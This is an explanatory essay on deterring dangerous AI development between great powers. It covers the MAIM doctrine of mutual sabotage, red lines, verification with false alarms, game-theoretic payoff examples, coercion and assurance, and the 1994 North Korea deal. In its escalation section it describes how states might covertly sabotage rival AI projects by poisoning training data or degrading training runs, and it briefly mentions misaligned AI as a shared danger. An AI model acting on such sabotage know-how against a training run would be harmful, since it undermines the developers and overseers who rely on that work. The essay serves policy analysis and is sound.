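In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect the great powers to attack each other's most ambitious AI projects whether or not a treaty exists. Iran, by contrast, had signed a treaty and accepted inspectors long before anyone attacked its centrifuges. The paper calls the resulting standoff between the great powers mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect them to sabotage the project before it is finished, and if every state knows this, none will try. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

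MAIM is partly a forecast. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates it as the claim that a great power will fear for its survival if a rival alone builds superintelligence, and so will stop the rival by force, with cyberattacks on data centres or physical strikes on chips and power supplies. Hendrycks and his co-authors think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes relations between the great powers. They also recommend it as a strategy and want governments to make the threat clearer and more orderly.

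If states fail to agree on a compute limit, they may end up with MAIM instead, so an agreement has to offer them something better. If they do agree, sabotage could be the penalty for diversion. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed such a penalty in *TIME* in 2023. He wanted an international moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The essay still concludes that MAIM is unlikely to work as Hendrycks and his co-authors describe it.

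### From espionage to open attack

The threat escalates in steps. A state begins with espionage to learn how far a rival has got. It may then turn to covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with training data or hackers quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. The next step is an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant. Missile strikes come next, though Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. The last step is to threaten things unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the target several chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a mild measure is enough before trying a harsher one.

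The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. A state with missile submarines can retaliate after enemy warheads have landed, but a state that waits until its rival has built superintelligence may have no way left to respond. MAIM therefore requires an attack before the feared harm, based on intelligence about an unfinished project, and the enforcer has the same problem with false alarms as in the earlier examples. Peter Wildeford's *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) makes the related point that rivals can see much less of each other's AI progress than of a nuclear attack, and can be less sure that their own response will work.

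Nuclear retaliation deters by punishment, which means that an act would bring a state more harm than benefit, whereas sabotage of an AI project deters mainly by denial, which means that the act would probably fail. MIRI notes that strategists often consider denial more stable than punishment, but only if the threatened state believes that its project would fail.

### Where to draw the line

A threat needs a red line that the other side can recognise, and the original paper does not define one precisely. Hendrycks later gave the example of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. He thinks that such a project would probably take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it.

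MIRI objects that this line comes very late. Some researchers expect automated research to speed up too quickly for anyone to respond, and a state could approach the line in small steps. If AI tools made a laboratory's research 10 percent faster each month, no single month would look like a breach, but after two years the research would be almost ten times as fast. Moving the line back to the abilities that make automated research possible doesn't help much, because a model trained to be better at ordinary programming will probably be better at AI research too. Developers also can't reliably predict these abilities and can increase them after training.

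Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). They argue that deterrence can work without precise lines or perfect information. US policy on Taiwan gives this some support. The United States has never said exactly what it would do if China attacked the island, a policy known as strategic ambiguity, and MIRI itself uses Taiwan to illustrate deterrence. But an invasion fleet is much easier to recognise than a gradual change in who writes a laboratory's code.

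A verified compute cap would greatly weaken this objection. With a limit of $10^{24}$ operations or 16 H100-equivalents, both sides have accepted a number, and only the definitions leave room for dispute over whether a state has exceeded it. MIRI's own remedy is similar. It would draw the line at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, early enough to prevent advanced AI development altogether. The drawback is that everyone would have to wait longer for some of AI's benefits, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors hope to stop only the dangerous projects.

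### Whether anyone would notice

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states could miss a real breakthrough, or mistake ordinary work for one and attack without cause.

Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that a state can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so it need not rely on spies alone. MIRI calls this circular, because the state is supposed to make the threat after a breach of the red line, but it can't see a breach until it has the inspections that the threat was meant to win.

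A state could escape the circle by threatening something else, such as the rival's trade or its ordinary data centres, unless the rival lets inspectors in. MIRI considers this route but finds it close to blackmail, which states have reason to resist, and warns that information obtained this way would need very careful checking. In an agreement, the parties accept inspectors in exchange for inspecting each other, so the circle doesn't arise. Under the cap, spies need to locate chips, which is difficult at small sites, but they don't have to judge how close a foreign model is to doing research by itself.

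### What sabotage can stop

Even if a state detects a dangerous project, sabotage may only delay it. MIRI points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and return to an earlier saved version. Physical damage is limited too. MIRI estimates that Stuxnet affected about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached, less than the fifth that Axelrod and Iliev report. Chips of several types, run by different companies, would be harder to hit all at once than identical centrifuges, and operators can cut the power when they notice an attack.

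How much this matters depends on how often the attacker can return. Suppose a project needs 18 months of work. If each attack destroys two weeks of progress and attacks come every six months, the project finishes about six weeks late. If each attack destroys two months of progress and attacks come every three months, the project takes four years. Only the second campaign might outlast the leaders who ordered the project, and it would require fifteen successful attacks, despite the repairs and security checks after each one.

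A delay can still be worth having. If a state is six months behind, setting the leader back nine months puts that state ahead, but also makes it the natural target. A MIRI essay describes this pattern in tabletop exercises about AI, where the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotage each other covertly while both projects continue more slowly. Its author had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even air strikes halted AI development, but admits that the sample is small. In similar games, disrupting the chip supply also slowed AI without stopping it, and made relations between the players less stable.

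Slowing a project may not deter a state that expects to gain enormously from finishing it. Suppose success is worth $G$, the project costs $K$ whether or not it succeeds, and holding back is worth nothing. The state will then hold back only if its chance of success is below $K/G$. If the project costs 50, sabotage has to push that chance below 50 percent when success is worth 100, and below 5 percent when it is worth 1,000. So the more a government expects to gain from superintelligence, the more reliable sabotage has to be. An agreement makes deterrence easier if the state would lose the benefits of compliance by pursuing the project. If those benefits are worth 40 and success is worth 1,000, sabotage has to push the chance of success below only 9 percent instead of 5 percent.

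MIRI suggests that this calculation may be too gloomy because governments often avoid risks. Leaders who face a high chance of wasting a huge investment may hold back even if the expected return favours going ahead. But leaders who think a rival is about to win may go ahead despite the risk.

### Dispersed and buried data centres

A state that expects attacks can spread its chips over many places. Suppose its AI project uses ten data centres, and a missile strike has an independent 70 percent chance of destroying each one. The project will survive 97 percent of the time if it can continue with a single site, but less than 1 percent of the time if it needs eight of the ten working together. Dispersal protects a project only if the project can run on what is left, and better algorithms and faster links between sites make that easier.

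The other defence is to build underground. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. Cooling the site and upgrading its chips would be difficult. Rivals could sabotage it during the extra years of construction, and it would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers once it was running. This is a good answer for a project that has to start from nothing, but a government that expects the contest to last ten years could still decide to start building now.

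A compute cap makes dispersed chips less of a problem if it comes with a register and a rule that chips stay in declared buildings. The enforcer then knows where most of its targets are, and moving chips to other buildings is itself a warning. The cap helps less with hidden chips, because it limits their number but the enforcer must still find them before it can strike. A register that doubles as a target list also gives states a reason not to fill it in honestly, as Iran's experience suggests.

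### The danger of retaliation

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Michael Mazarr of the American research institute RAND, calls MAIM a useful idea but rejects its central threat. In his view, neither the United States nor China could do enough damage without nuclear weapons to make the threat credible. He adds that their intelligence is too weak, that there is no clear threshold for an attack, and that a doctrine of sabotage would itself be destabilising.

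MIRI sees a danger of escalation for a different reason. If sabotaging the AI project isn't enough to guarantee that it fails, an attacker who wants to deter a determined state has to threaten things that state values more, such as its other industries or its armed forces. Deterrence by denial then becomes deterrence by punishment, and the contest looks much more like an ordinary confrontation between nuclear powers.

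Hendrycks and his co-authors reply in part that the attacker can start with small measures and stop. They also recommend building data centres in remote places, so that a strike would kill fewer people. History partly supports them, since Iran answered Stuxnet with cyberattacks rather than missiles. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so its enemies could later try open force without risking nuclear retaliation.

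If missiles hit a Chinese or American data centre, the government that owned it would face the same pressure to retaliate with a compute-limit agreement as without one. Mazarr's doubt about whether the threat is credible therefore also applies to an enforcer of such an agreement. The agreement could make an attack look more legitimate to other governments if inspectors had confirmed the breach first, and a private warning through its own channels might settle the matter before any attack.

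MIRI also asks why, if the forecast was right, states weren't already threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects in 2025, beyond imposing export controls. Leaders may not have believed that any project was close to superintelligence, or some sabotage may have stayed secret. Iranian drones damaged Amazon's data centres in March 2026, but as part of a war that had already started. The strikes are evidence that states will attack data centres, but not that they will do so to stop an AI project.

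### Root's sabotage game

Whether two states would sabotage each other depends on what each expects the other to do. The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do better if both cooperate, but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other chooses. In Root's version, mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage if the game is played for a single round.

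Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a national AI project makes 10 units of progress a year if left alone and 6 if a rival sabotages it, and sabotage costs the saboteur 1. Each government values its own progress, plus half of its lead or minus half of its deficit. Its payoffs are then:

| | The rival holds back | The rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| The government holds back | 10 | 4 |
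| The government sabotages | 11 | 5 |

The government gains 1 from sabotage whether or not its rival sabotages, so it sabotages. The rival does the same, and both get 5 when they could have had 10. This result depends on how much they care about being ahead. Sabotage takes 4 units from the rival and 1 from the saboteur, so it is worthwhile only if a unit of lead is worth more than a quarter of a unit of progress. Two governments that cared mostly about their own growth would not sabotage each other.

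Root finds that repeated rounds make the competition worse, as do the prospect of "wonder weapons" from a breakthrough and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. In most games of this sort, repetition encourages restraint. If each year counts for 90 percent as much as the one before, a government that starts a permanent exchange of sabotage gains 1 in the first year but gives up 5 in every later year. Those later losses are worth 45 in first-year terms, so the government ought to hold back.

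Such a result can occur if one side wins before the punishment arrives. In the example, permanent mutual restraint is worth 100, and starting the sabotage is worth 56. Suppose the first saboteur also has some chance of a breakthrough that ends the contest in its favour and is worth 500. Sabotage then becomes the better choice once that chance exceeds 11 percent, or 33 percent if the breakthrough is worth only 200. Gan's point that repeated renewals could sustain a pause therefore holds only if neither side expects to win outright between one renewal and the next.

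### When the danger is shared

Root's last version adds dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, and AI that doesn't do what its makers intended. He finds that these dangers could make cooperation possible.

To see why, suppose each unit of progress by either side adds $k$ of danger for both governments. If both race, each produces 10 units a year and gets $10 - 20k$. If both agree to slow down to 6 units, each gets $6 - 12k$, which is better when $k$ is above 0.5. But a government that secretly returns to full speed gains 4 units of progress and a lead worth 2, while adding only $4k$ of danger for itself, so it is tempted to cheat when $k$ is below 1.5. Above that, each government would slow down even if the other didn't. Between 0.5 and 1.5, both want the agreement, but neither will keep it without enforcement.

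Sabotage could enforce the agreement. When $k = 1$, a government that does nothing about a cheating rival gets $-12$, and one that sabotages the rival back to 6 units gets $-7$. The government therefore gains 5 by carrying out the threat, and the rival gains nothing by cheating. In Gan's model, the threat to resume racing became less credible as AI grew more dangerous. The threat of sabotage becomes more credible, because sabotage reduces the danger to the saboteur too. This is the best argument for using MAIM to enforce an agreement, and a threat of sabotage would suit the MIRI staff's view of the risks better than a threat to race.

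The argument leaves out the risk that a response starts a war. If a war would do 1,000 units of harm, a response that gains 5 units is worth carrying out only when the chance that it starts a war is below 0.5 percent.

The same numbers allow a rough comparison between an agreement and MAIM. With $k = 1$, each side gets $-10$ from free racing, $-7$ from mutual sabotage and $-6$ from an agreed slowdown. Mutual sabotage is better than an open race because it slows two dangerous projects, and the agreement improves on it only by avoiding the losses from the attacks. But a 1 percent yearly chance that mutual sabotage leads to war would lower its payoff by another 10 units and make it by far the worst of the three. Whether a government prefers a compute-limit agreement to MAIM may therefore depend less on its view of AI than on its view of escalation.

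### How people choose in exercises

In the games above, each government places a fixed value on being ahead, but RAND has also run exercises in which people make that judgement themselves. Its Day After AGI exercises simulate a meeting of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Participants play the committee's members and face an AI development that is both an acute crisis and a sign of where the technology may be going. Led by someone playing the National Security Advisor, they must recommend what the government should do. Girven, also of RAND, mentions scenarios called Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency.

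*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of another scenario, Two Moonshots. Participants who saw an advantage in getting to AGI first favoured more aggressive responses. In the sabotage example, this corresponds to placing a higher value on the lead, which changes the choice from restraint to sabotage.

A second line of RAND research supports this view. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI, finds an attack most likely if leaders think AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. Import AI warns that the better advisers explain to governments how powerful AI could become, the more reason they may give leaders to attack. A separate RAND model also weighs the gain from being first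 against the risks that leaders perceive, but it addresses whether to speed up AI development rather than whether to sabotage a rival.

Six runs are too few to measure how strongly a belief in first-mover advantage affects the choice. The belief may not be the cause, since people who already favour tough policies may also be quicker to think that the first country will win. Participants in a simulated committee meeting also don't face the other side's reaction to the response they recommend, so it is easier for them to recommend an aggressive one than it would be in office. The MIRI essay's tabletop exercises, which have teams for both countries, usually resulted in a long exchange of covert sabotage that neither side won.

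## When tolerance or a new bargain works better

To avoid or end a long exchange of sabotage, a government has to accommodate its rival in some way. In the example with three responses, accommodation meant doing nothing, with a loss of 100 if the diversion was real. An enforcer can often do better than that, but what works depends on why the suspect moved the chips.

| Response | An example with compute | What it assumes about the suspect's motive | What happens if the assumption is wrong |
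|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a small breach | The enforcer notices 40 unregistered chips at a university and does nothing | Carelessness, or a gain too small to matter | The suspect moves the rest in small lots |
| Asking for an explanation | The enforcer asks in private where 3,000 "defective" chips went | The suspect is innocent, or would rather put things right than face exposure | The suspect gains time and learns what the enforcer can see |
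| Paying for compliance | The suspect hands over hidden chips in return for time on a shared data centre | It wants something the enforcer can supply more cheaply than the hidden chips can | It takes the payment and keeps some of the chips |
| Rewriting the limit | The parties raise the cap for medical models | The limit is too tight or badly worded, and the suspect would keep a better one | The suspect soon exceeds the new limit too |

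A state may also divert chips because it fears what a stronger rival will do with AI, and the enforcer then has to reassure it. Suppose the enforcer is certain of the diversion but not of the motive. If the motive is fear, reassurance ends the diversion and leaves a loss of 10. If the suspect wants to win a race, it takes the concessions and keeps diverting chips, and the loss is 110. Reassurance is therefore better than covert disruption, which has a loss of 40, if the chance that the motive is fear exceeds 70 percent. It is better than a strike, which has a loss of 20, if that chance exceeds 90 percent. Because the best choice depends on these odds, intelligence about motives can be as valuable as intelligence about chips.

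Parties will need to rewrite limits even if nobody cheats, because better algorithms make a fixed cap on computation less restrictive every year. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes devices on AI chips that would let other states verify how the chips are used, and calls for states to monitor and renegotiate the technical thresholds. The timing of a state's request for a change is also evidence of its motive. A state that asks for a higher cap before it exceeds the old one has drawn attention to itself, which a state planning to cheat would usually avoid.

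### Cooperation when some alarms are false

If the parties to an agreement ignore every alarm, they can cheat without consequence, but if they end the agreement at the first alarm, they may lose a good agreement to a false alarm. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter (1984) studied a cartel with the same problem in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. Its members agree to restrict output, but each sees only the market price, which may fall because somebody cheated or because customers bought less. In their solution, a low enough price sets off a price war of fixed length, after which the firms cooperate again. Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, so every price war follows a fall in demand. The firms know this but have to fight anyway, because cheating would be profitable if they didn't. George Downs and David Rocke (1990), in *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races,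 and Arms Control*, examined the related problem of states that limit their own weapons but can't fully observe each other's.

Suppose restraint under a compute-limit agreement is worth 1 a year to each of two states, and an open race is worth 0. Cheating adds 0.5 in the year it happens, and each state values next year's payoff at $\delta = 0.9$ of this year's. An alarm goes off with probability $h$ in a year when one of them cheats and $f$ when both comply. After an alarm they suspend the agreement for $T$ years and race, then return to it. The agreement is worth

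$$V = \frac{1}{1-\delta(1-f)-f\delta^{T+1}}$$

to a state that complies. Cheating raises the chance of a suspension by $h-f$, so the threat of suspension deters it when

$$\delta\,(h-f)\,(1-\delta^T)\,V \ge 0.5$$

With 80 percent detection and 10 percent false alarms, a one-year suspension is enough to deter cheating, because the average loss from cheating is 0.58, slightly more than the gain. With the weaker source, the suspension must last five years, because a four-year suspension makes the average loss only 0.48.

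| | 80% detection, 10% false alarms | 60% detection, 30% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest suspension that deters cheating | 1 year | 5 years |
| Value of the agreement with that suspension | 9.17 | 4.75 |
| Value if any alarm ends the agreement for good | 5.26 | 2.70 |
| Share of years spent racing | 9% | 60% |
| Largest yearly gain from cheating that any suspension deters | 3.3 | 0.73 |

An agreement with no false alarms would be worth 10, so with good intelligence and short suspensions, the states keep most of the benefit. With poor intelligence, they race in three years out of five, even though neither ever cheats.

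A suspension is easier to carry out than the air strike in the one-shot inspection game, which required a government to bomb a state it knew to be almost certainly innocent. With a suspension, a state that expects its partner to race for a year does better by racing too, so once both states believe the threat, both have an incentive to carry it out.

With the better source, the two states could let about one in seven alarms pass, chosen at random, and still deter cheating. But this would raise the value of the agreement only from 9.17 to 9.29.

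Asking for an explanation can be worth far more. Suppose that with the weaker source, private consultation lets an innocent state clear up two false alarms in three, while a guilty state explains away one true alarm in six. The effective rates become 50 percent detection and 10 percent false alarms. A two-year suspension then deters cheating, and the agreement is worth 8.54 instead of 4.75, even though a larger share of any cheating would go unpunished. From 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union could privately raise doubts about each other's compliance in the Standing Consultative Commission.

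The example works only if governments are patient. If leaders value next year at less than about 43 percent of this year, perhaps because they expect to lose office, no suspension deters them, even with the better source. Both sides must also see the same alarm. If the enforcer suspends the agreement on evidence from a secret source, an innocent partner may mistake the suspension for cheating. Finally, a year of cheating must bring only a modest gain. As in Gan's agreement game, a state that can permanently overtake its rival before anyone reacts has little to fear from a later suspension.

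### Why a bargain can fail when both sides want it

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Robert Powell, 2006) explains how two states can fight even when both would prefer a settlement and know everything about each other. If power is about to shift, the rising state would like to promise not to use its new power. But it will have every reason to break that promise later, so the declining state may attack while it still can.

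Diversion creates this problem whether the suspect keeps the chips or gives them up. A hidden project will make the suspect stronger, which tempts the enforcer to strike early. If the suspect surrenders the chips, it becomes weaker and has reason to doubt that the enforcer will keep its side of the bargain.

Suppose hidden chips are worth 6 a year to a suspect, and the enforcer offers it 8 a year to destroy them. Without the chips or the payments, the suspect would get 2 a year. At a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the chips is worth 60 and an honoured deal is worth 80, but the deal is worth only 26 if the payments stop after the first year. So even though an honoured deal is much better than keeping the chips, the suspect should accept only if it thinks the payments have at least a 63 percent chance of continuing.

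Dividing the deal into steps reduces the risk. If the suspect destroys the chips in ten equal lots, each after a payment, it risks losing 4 units of future value at a time to a broken promise, instead of 40 at once. The last lot is still a problem. The enforcer has little reason to keep paying after that lot is destroyed, so the suspect may want to keep it.

Spaniel (2019) models one state offering another concessions to give up its nuclear programme, and finds that such deals can last. If a threat of preventive war is credible, or the weapons cost too much, the second state doesn't build even without concessions. Otherwise, the first state offers concessions in line with the programme's value, and the second accepts at once. The concessions continue because stopping them would give the second state a reason to build again.

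That result is less encouraging for AI chips because so few firms can make them. A state that destroyed its stock might be unable to replace it for years, and would lose the leverage that keeps the other side paying. The parties could instead seal the chips in an inspected building, and the owner could reclaim them if the payments stopped. This would make the promise of payment more believable, but it would also let a state that never meant to comply start using the chips again within days.

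Bas and Coe, in *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), find that deals to stop a nuclear programme are most likely when the programme is rudimentary or seems close to success. They also find that a deal is possible only if damaging conflict would otherwise follow, because both sides then gain by avoiding it. The threat of sanctions can enforce an early deal, while a late deal relies on the threat of immediate conflict and still has to be more generous. They find support for these predictions in the record of deals over nuclear programmes.

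The prospect of a generous late deal can also prevent an early one. Suppose a suspect turns down a deal worth 10 units now because it hopes for one worth 20 in three years, and expects nothing if the project fails before then. At an annual discount factor of 0.9, refusing is the better choice if the project's chance of surviving that long is above 69 percent. The enforcer therefore needs to make a late deal look unlikely, but it will want to offer one if the project survives. With AI, the enforcer may not know which stage the project has reached.

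### Threats need an end

American threats against other states have succeeded only 18 to 31 percent of the time, depending on how one counts. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, argues that many fail because the target expects punishment whatever it does. A threat gives the target a reason to comply only if complying averts the punishment. Pauly uses the term "coercive assurance" for the coercer's pledge, spoken or implied, not to punish a target that complies. He finds that making a threat more credible often makes this pledge less credible.

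Suppose keeping hidden chips is worth 5 to a suspect and an embargo would cost it 10. It should give up the chips only if compliance lowers the chance of an embargo by at least 50 percentage points. If the chance is 90 percent when it defies the enforcer and 50 percent when it complies, the difference is only 40 points, so it will keep the chips. Suppose the enforcer's legislature then writes the embargo into law. Defiance now makes the embargo certain, but repeal is so difficult that compliance still leaves a 70 percent chance of it. The tougher law makes surrender less attractive because compliance now lowers the chance by only 30 points.

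Assurance offers to end a punishment, while a reward offers a benefit that the target never had. The Toda Peace Institute's policy brief on Korea gives the American offer of 2019 as an example. Washington would have lifted some sanctions if North Korea disarmed, which is assurance, and would also have provided aid and investment, which are rewards.

Pauly gives three reasons why targets doubt that the pressure will end, and each has a counterpart with compute:

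- A coercer may punish one state for several things at once. In the 1980s South Africa's leaders saw no point in giving up their nuclear weapons programme when sanctions over apartheid would continue. American controls on chip sales to China already serve economic and military competition, so a threat of embargo would give China little reason to comply unless compliance also brought some of those controls to an end.
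- Another state may carry out the punishment. A suspect might settle with the treaty body and still face sabotage by a neighbour, so the enforcer has to show that it can restrain its allies.
- A confession may reveal new offences. A state that hands over 5,000 hidden chips has proved that it hid them, and may expect demands for more. Pauly recommends telling the target what the coercer already knows, as American and British officials did with Libya in 2003. The enforcer would have to weigh this against the loss of a secret source.

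Iraq had destroyed its programme after the Gulf War, but by the late 1990s its leaders thought no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul and colleagues argue that a coercer needs a reputation for restraint as well as resolve, because power makes its threats easier to believe but its promises harder to believe. Muammar Qaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later American and British aircraft helped to overthrow him. The uprising that led to the intervention had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, but a government deciding whether to surrender its chips will probably remember what happened to him. CNAS (2019), a commentary from a Washington think tank, lists Libya with Iraq, Iran and North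 Korea as countries that the United States punished even after they took steps to limit their programmes.

### Do concessions reward cheating?

If a state is offered aid after hiding chips, other states may hide chips too. HCSS (2025), a paper from a research centre in The Hague, argues that nuclear disarmament already has this problem, because the present system rewards states that build weapons and endangers those that comply. An enforcer that offers aid only to states it catches hiding chips would also be rewarding violations.

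In the suspension example, whether payment helps depends on how long the suspension lasts. With the better source and a one-year suspension, a suspect that cheats gains 0.5 and loses 0.58, a narrow margin. If it also received more than about 0.13 after each alarm, cheating would be worthwhile. With a two-year suspension, the payment could be almost 1 before that happened, so an enforcer can offer a generous settlement if it also suspends for longer.

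Rewarding states for complying has the opposite effect. Suppose each state gets an extra 0.25 in every year that the agreement is in force, perhaps as time on a shared data centre for medical research. With the weaker source, the suspension needed to deter cheating falls from five years to three, because each state has more to lose. Someone has to fund the benefit, but every state that complies receives it, so no state has to cheat to qualify.

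Refusing to make concessions also does harm if the alternative is a strike or a finished project. If a settlement spares the enforcer 50 units of harm in the present dispute, and each later diversion it encourages does 100 units of harm, settling is worthwhile as long as every two settlements cause fewer than one extra diversion on average. Nobody knows how many diversions a settlement over compute would encourage, but the number is probably smaller if the suspect loses the hidden chips, accepts more inspections and gets back only what compliant states already have.

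### What reassurance could mean for AI

A state may hide chips as insurance against a rival that is about to become overwhelmingly powerful. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could calm that fear. They imagine that it develops AI far ahead of everyone else and gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could get its way in every field and stay in that position. They doubt that this outcome is technically certain, but a government might attack first if it expects the United States to gain such an advantage. They use "restraint" to mean convincing such a government that the United States would not use the advantage to threaten its survival.

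In Patell and Guest's model, the rival loses $c$ if it starts a preventive war and a larger amount, $V_B$, if it is overwhelmed. It attacks when it thinks the chance of being overwhelmed is above $c/V_B$. If these losses are 30 and 100, the threshold is 30 percent. Suppose the rival sees an 80 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 70 percent chance that the United States would get it, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then use it against the rival. The product is 34 percent, so the rival attacks. If reassurance lowers only the last figure to 50 percent, the product is 28 percent and the rival doesn't attack. They therefore think restraint is more feasible than it first looks, because a rival that already doubts it will be overwhelmed needs only a little more reassurance.

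Promises face two difficulties. First, power can shift, so a penalty that restrains the United States today may be trivial to it once AI has made it enormously rich. Second, a government's aims can change, through an election or through the experience of holding power.

These difficulties rule out some familiar signals. Spending money in advance doesn't distinguish a peaceful government from an aggressive one, because an aggressive one would also spend it to avoid being attacked before it was ready. A public promise works only if the government would lose more by breaking it than it would gain from domination, and voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. A deposit is more promising, because the United States would place something valuable under another party's control and lose it if it broke its word.

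Computing power is one of the better candidates for a deposit. The United States could house many of its chips in a country where it has little control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke the agreement. The owner loses little in the meantime, so the arrangement could last indefinitely, whereas the holder of a cash deposit must eventually return it. But the deposit must be worth more than the gain from aggression. At the price MIRI used, a million H100s would cost about $31 billion, which may be far too little. A powerful state might also try to recover the chips by force, although it would have to attack the host at the same time as its real target.

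Patell and Guest propose milder steps for the near term. AI companies could write respect for national sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could demand earlier notice of covert action, or a say before any first strike. They also describe "foreclosure guarantees", which would make aggression impossible instead of just deterring it, for example by building AI systems that reliably refuse to help with it. Nobody yet knows how to build such systems, or how to prove to a rival that there are no other systems that would help. Ruling out secret American data centres would require the same intrusive tracking of chips that a compute-limit agreement needs.

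They answer the charge that they concede too much by arguing that restraint serves the United States, because a war with a near-equal would be ruinous even if the United States won. They admit that their bolder ideas are far outside present policy. A country that expects to dominate also seems unlikely to limit itself unless it takes the threat of attack seriously. The exchange could be fairer under a compute-limit agreement, since both sides could deposit chips and each would give up the same kind of advantage. Forfeiting a deposit would still require very reliable evidence. If a false alarm could trigger forfeiture, an innocent state would risk losing its deposit every year, and a larger deposit would make it less willing to join.

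### North Korea, 1994–2002

The United States came close to bombing North Korea's nuclear programme in 1994 and then agreed to pay for a freeze. By the end of the 1980s, a small reactor at Yongbyon could make up to one bomb's worth of plutonium a year, and two larger reactors under construction would have raised the total to about thirty bombs' worth. North Korea told inspectors in 1992 that it had separated plutonium once, producing about 90 grams. The inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times, and satellite pictures showed two sites that seemed to hold the waste. When the IAEA asked to inspect both sites, North Korea refused. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though it later suspended its withdrawal.

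American intelligence thought it more likely than not that North Korea already had one or two bombs, but the State Department's analysts disagreed. The reactor was visible, so the dispute was about what had happened to material already removed from it. In May 1994 the operators began to unload the reactor's 8,000 fuel rods. The unloading destroyed much of the evidence about the reactor's past use and made available fuel with enough plutonium for about five more bombs.

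The Pentagon drew up a plan to attack Yongbyon with precision bombs. William Perry, then defence secretary, and his former assistant Ashton Carter wrote in 2002 that they had been confident the attack would destroy the reactor without spreading radioactivity, but had thought it might start a major war. The journalist Don Oberdorfer reports in *The Two Koreas* that commanders expected a war to cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first three months. Such losses can make a strike worse than tolerance even when the diversion is certain. In June, while President Bill Clinton was discussing reinforcements with his advisers, former president Jimmy Carter called from Pyongyang to say that North Korea would freeze its programme and talk.

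The Agreed Framework followed in October. North Korea would freeze the three reactors and its reprocessing plant, leave the fuel rods in storage under inspection, and eventually dismantle the complex. An American-led consortium would build two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for weapons, and ship heavy fuel oil in the meantime. The two governments would move towards normal relations. Inspectors would not visit the suspected waste sites until a large part of the first new reactor was complete. The United States in effect tolerated a probable past violation to prevent a much larger future one.

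In *Normalization by Other Means* (2020), Christopher Lawrence, a Georgetown University scholar, explains why the deal provided reactors when oil or coal power stations would have been cheaper, quicker and better suited to North Korea's grid. Once North Korea gave up its plutonium, it would have nothing left to hold the United States to its promises. A large reactor ties both sides together for decades, through money already spent, foreign fuel and shared worries about safety. The two sides were to take irreversible steps in turn, with North Korea dismantling its old reactors as the consortium built the new ones. By the end, American allies would have spent about $5 billion and North Korea would have scrapped its old complex.

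The project soon fell behind. Clinton's officials knew Congress would not fund the reactors, so South Korea and Japan agreed to pay for most of the work. The fuel oil often arrived late for lack of American money. Lawrence thinks shifting the cost to allies weakened the design, because the United States then had little to lose by abandoning the deal. North Korea complained that the delays showed a lack of commitment.

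The freeze also covered only plutonium, though a bomb can use enriched uranium instead. The Agreed Framework did not list enrichment plants among the facilities to be frozen, but in it North Korea recommitted to a 1992 declaration with South Korea in which it had promised not to enrich uranium. In 2002 the George W. Bush administration concluded from North Korea's purchases that it was secretly working on enrichment. American officials said the North Koreans admitted this when confronted in October, but North Korea denied making any such admission.

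The consortium stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted the small reactor and extracted plutonium from the stored rods. It tested a bomb in 2006. In 2007 an American intelligence official told the Senate that the agencies had high confidence that the earlier purchases had taken place, but only moderate confidence that the enrichment effort was continuing. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges. The enrichment programme clearly existed by then, but the hall doesn't show how far it had got in 2002.

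According to Lawrence, one camp concludes that North Korea always meant to cheat, while another says that both sides did. Aoki (2018) notes in *The Domestic Politics of Implementation* that the breakdown of this deal and later talks has led many people to believe that cooperation can't constrain North Korea. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, argues that North Korea would almost certainly have a larger arsenal without the deal. These judgements differ partly because they are based on different standards. The deal failed to end the programme but did well at slowing it for eight years.

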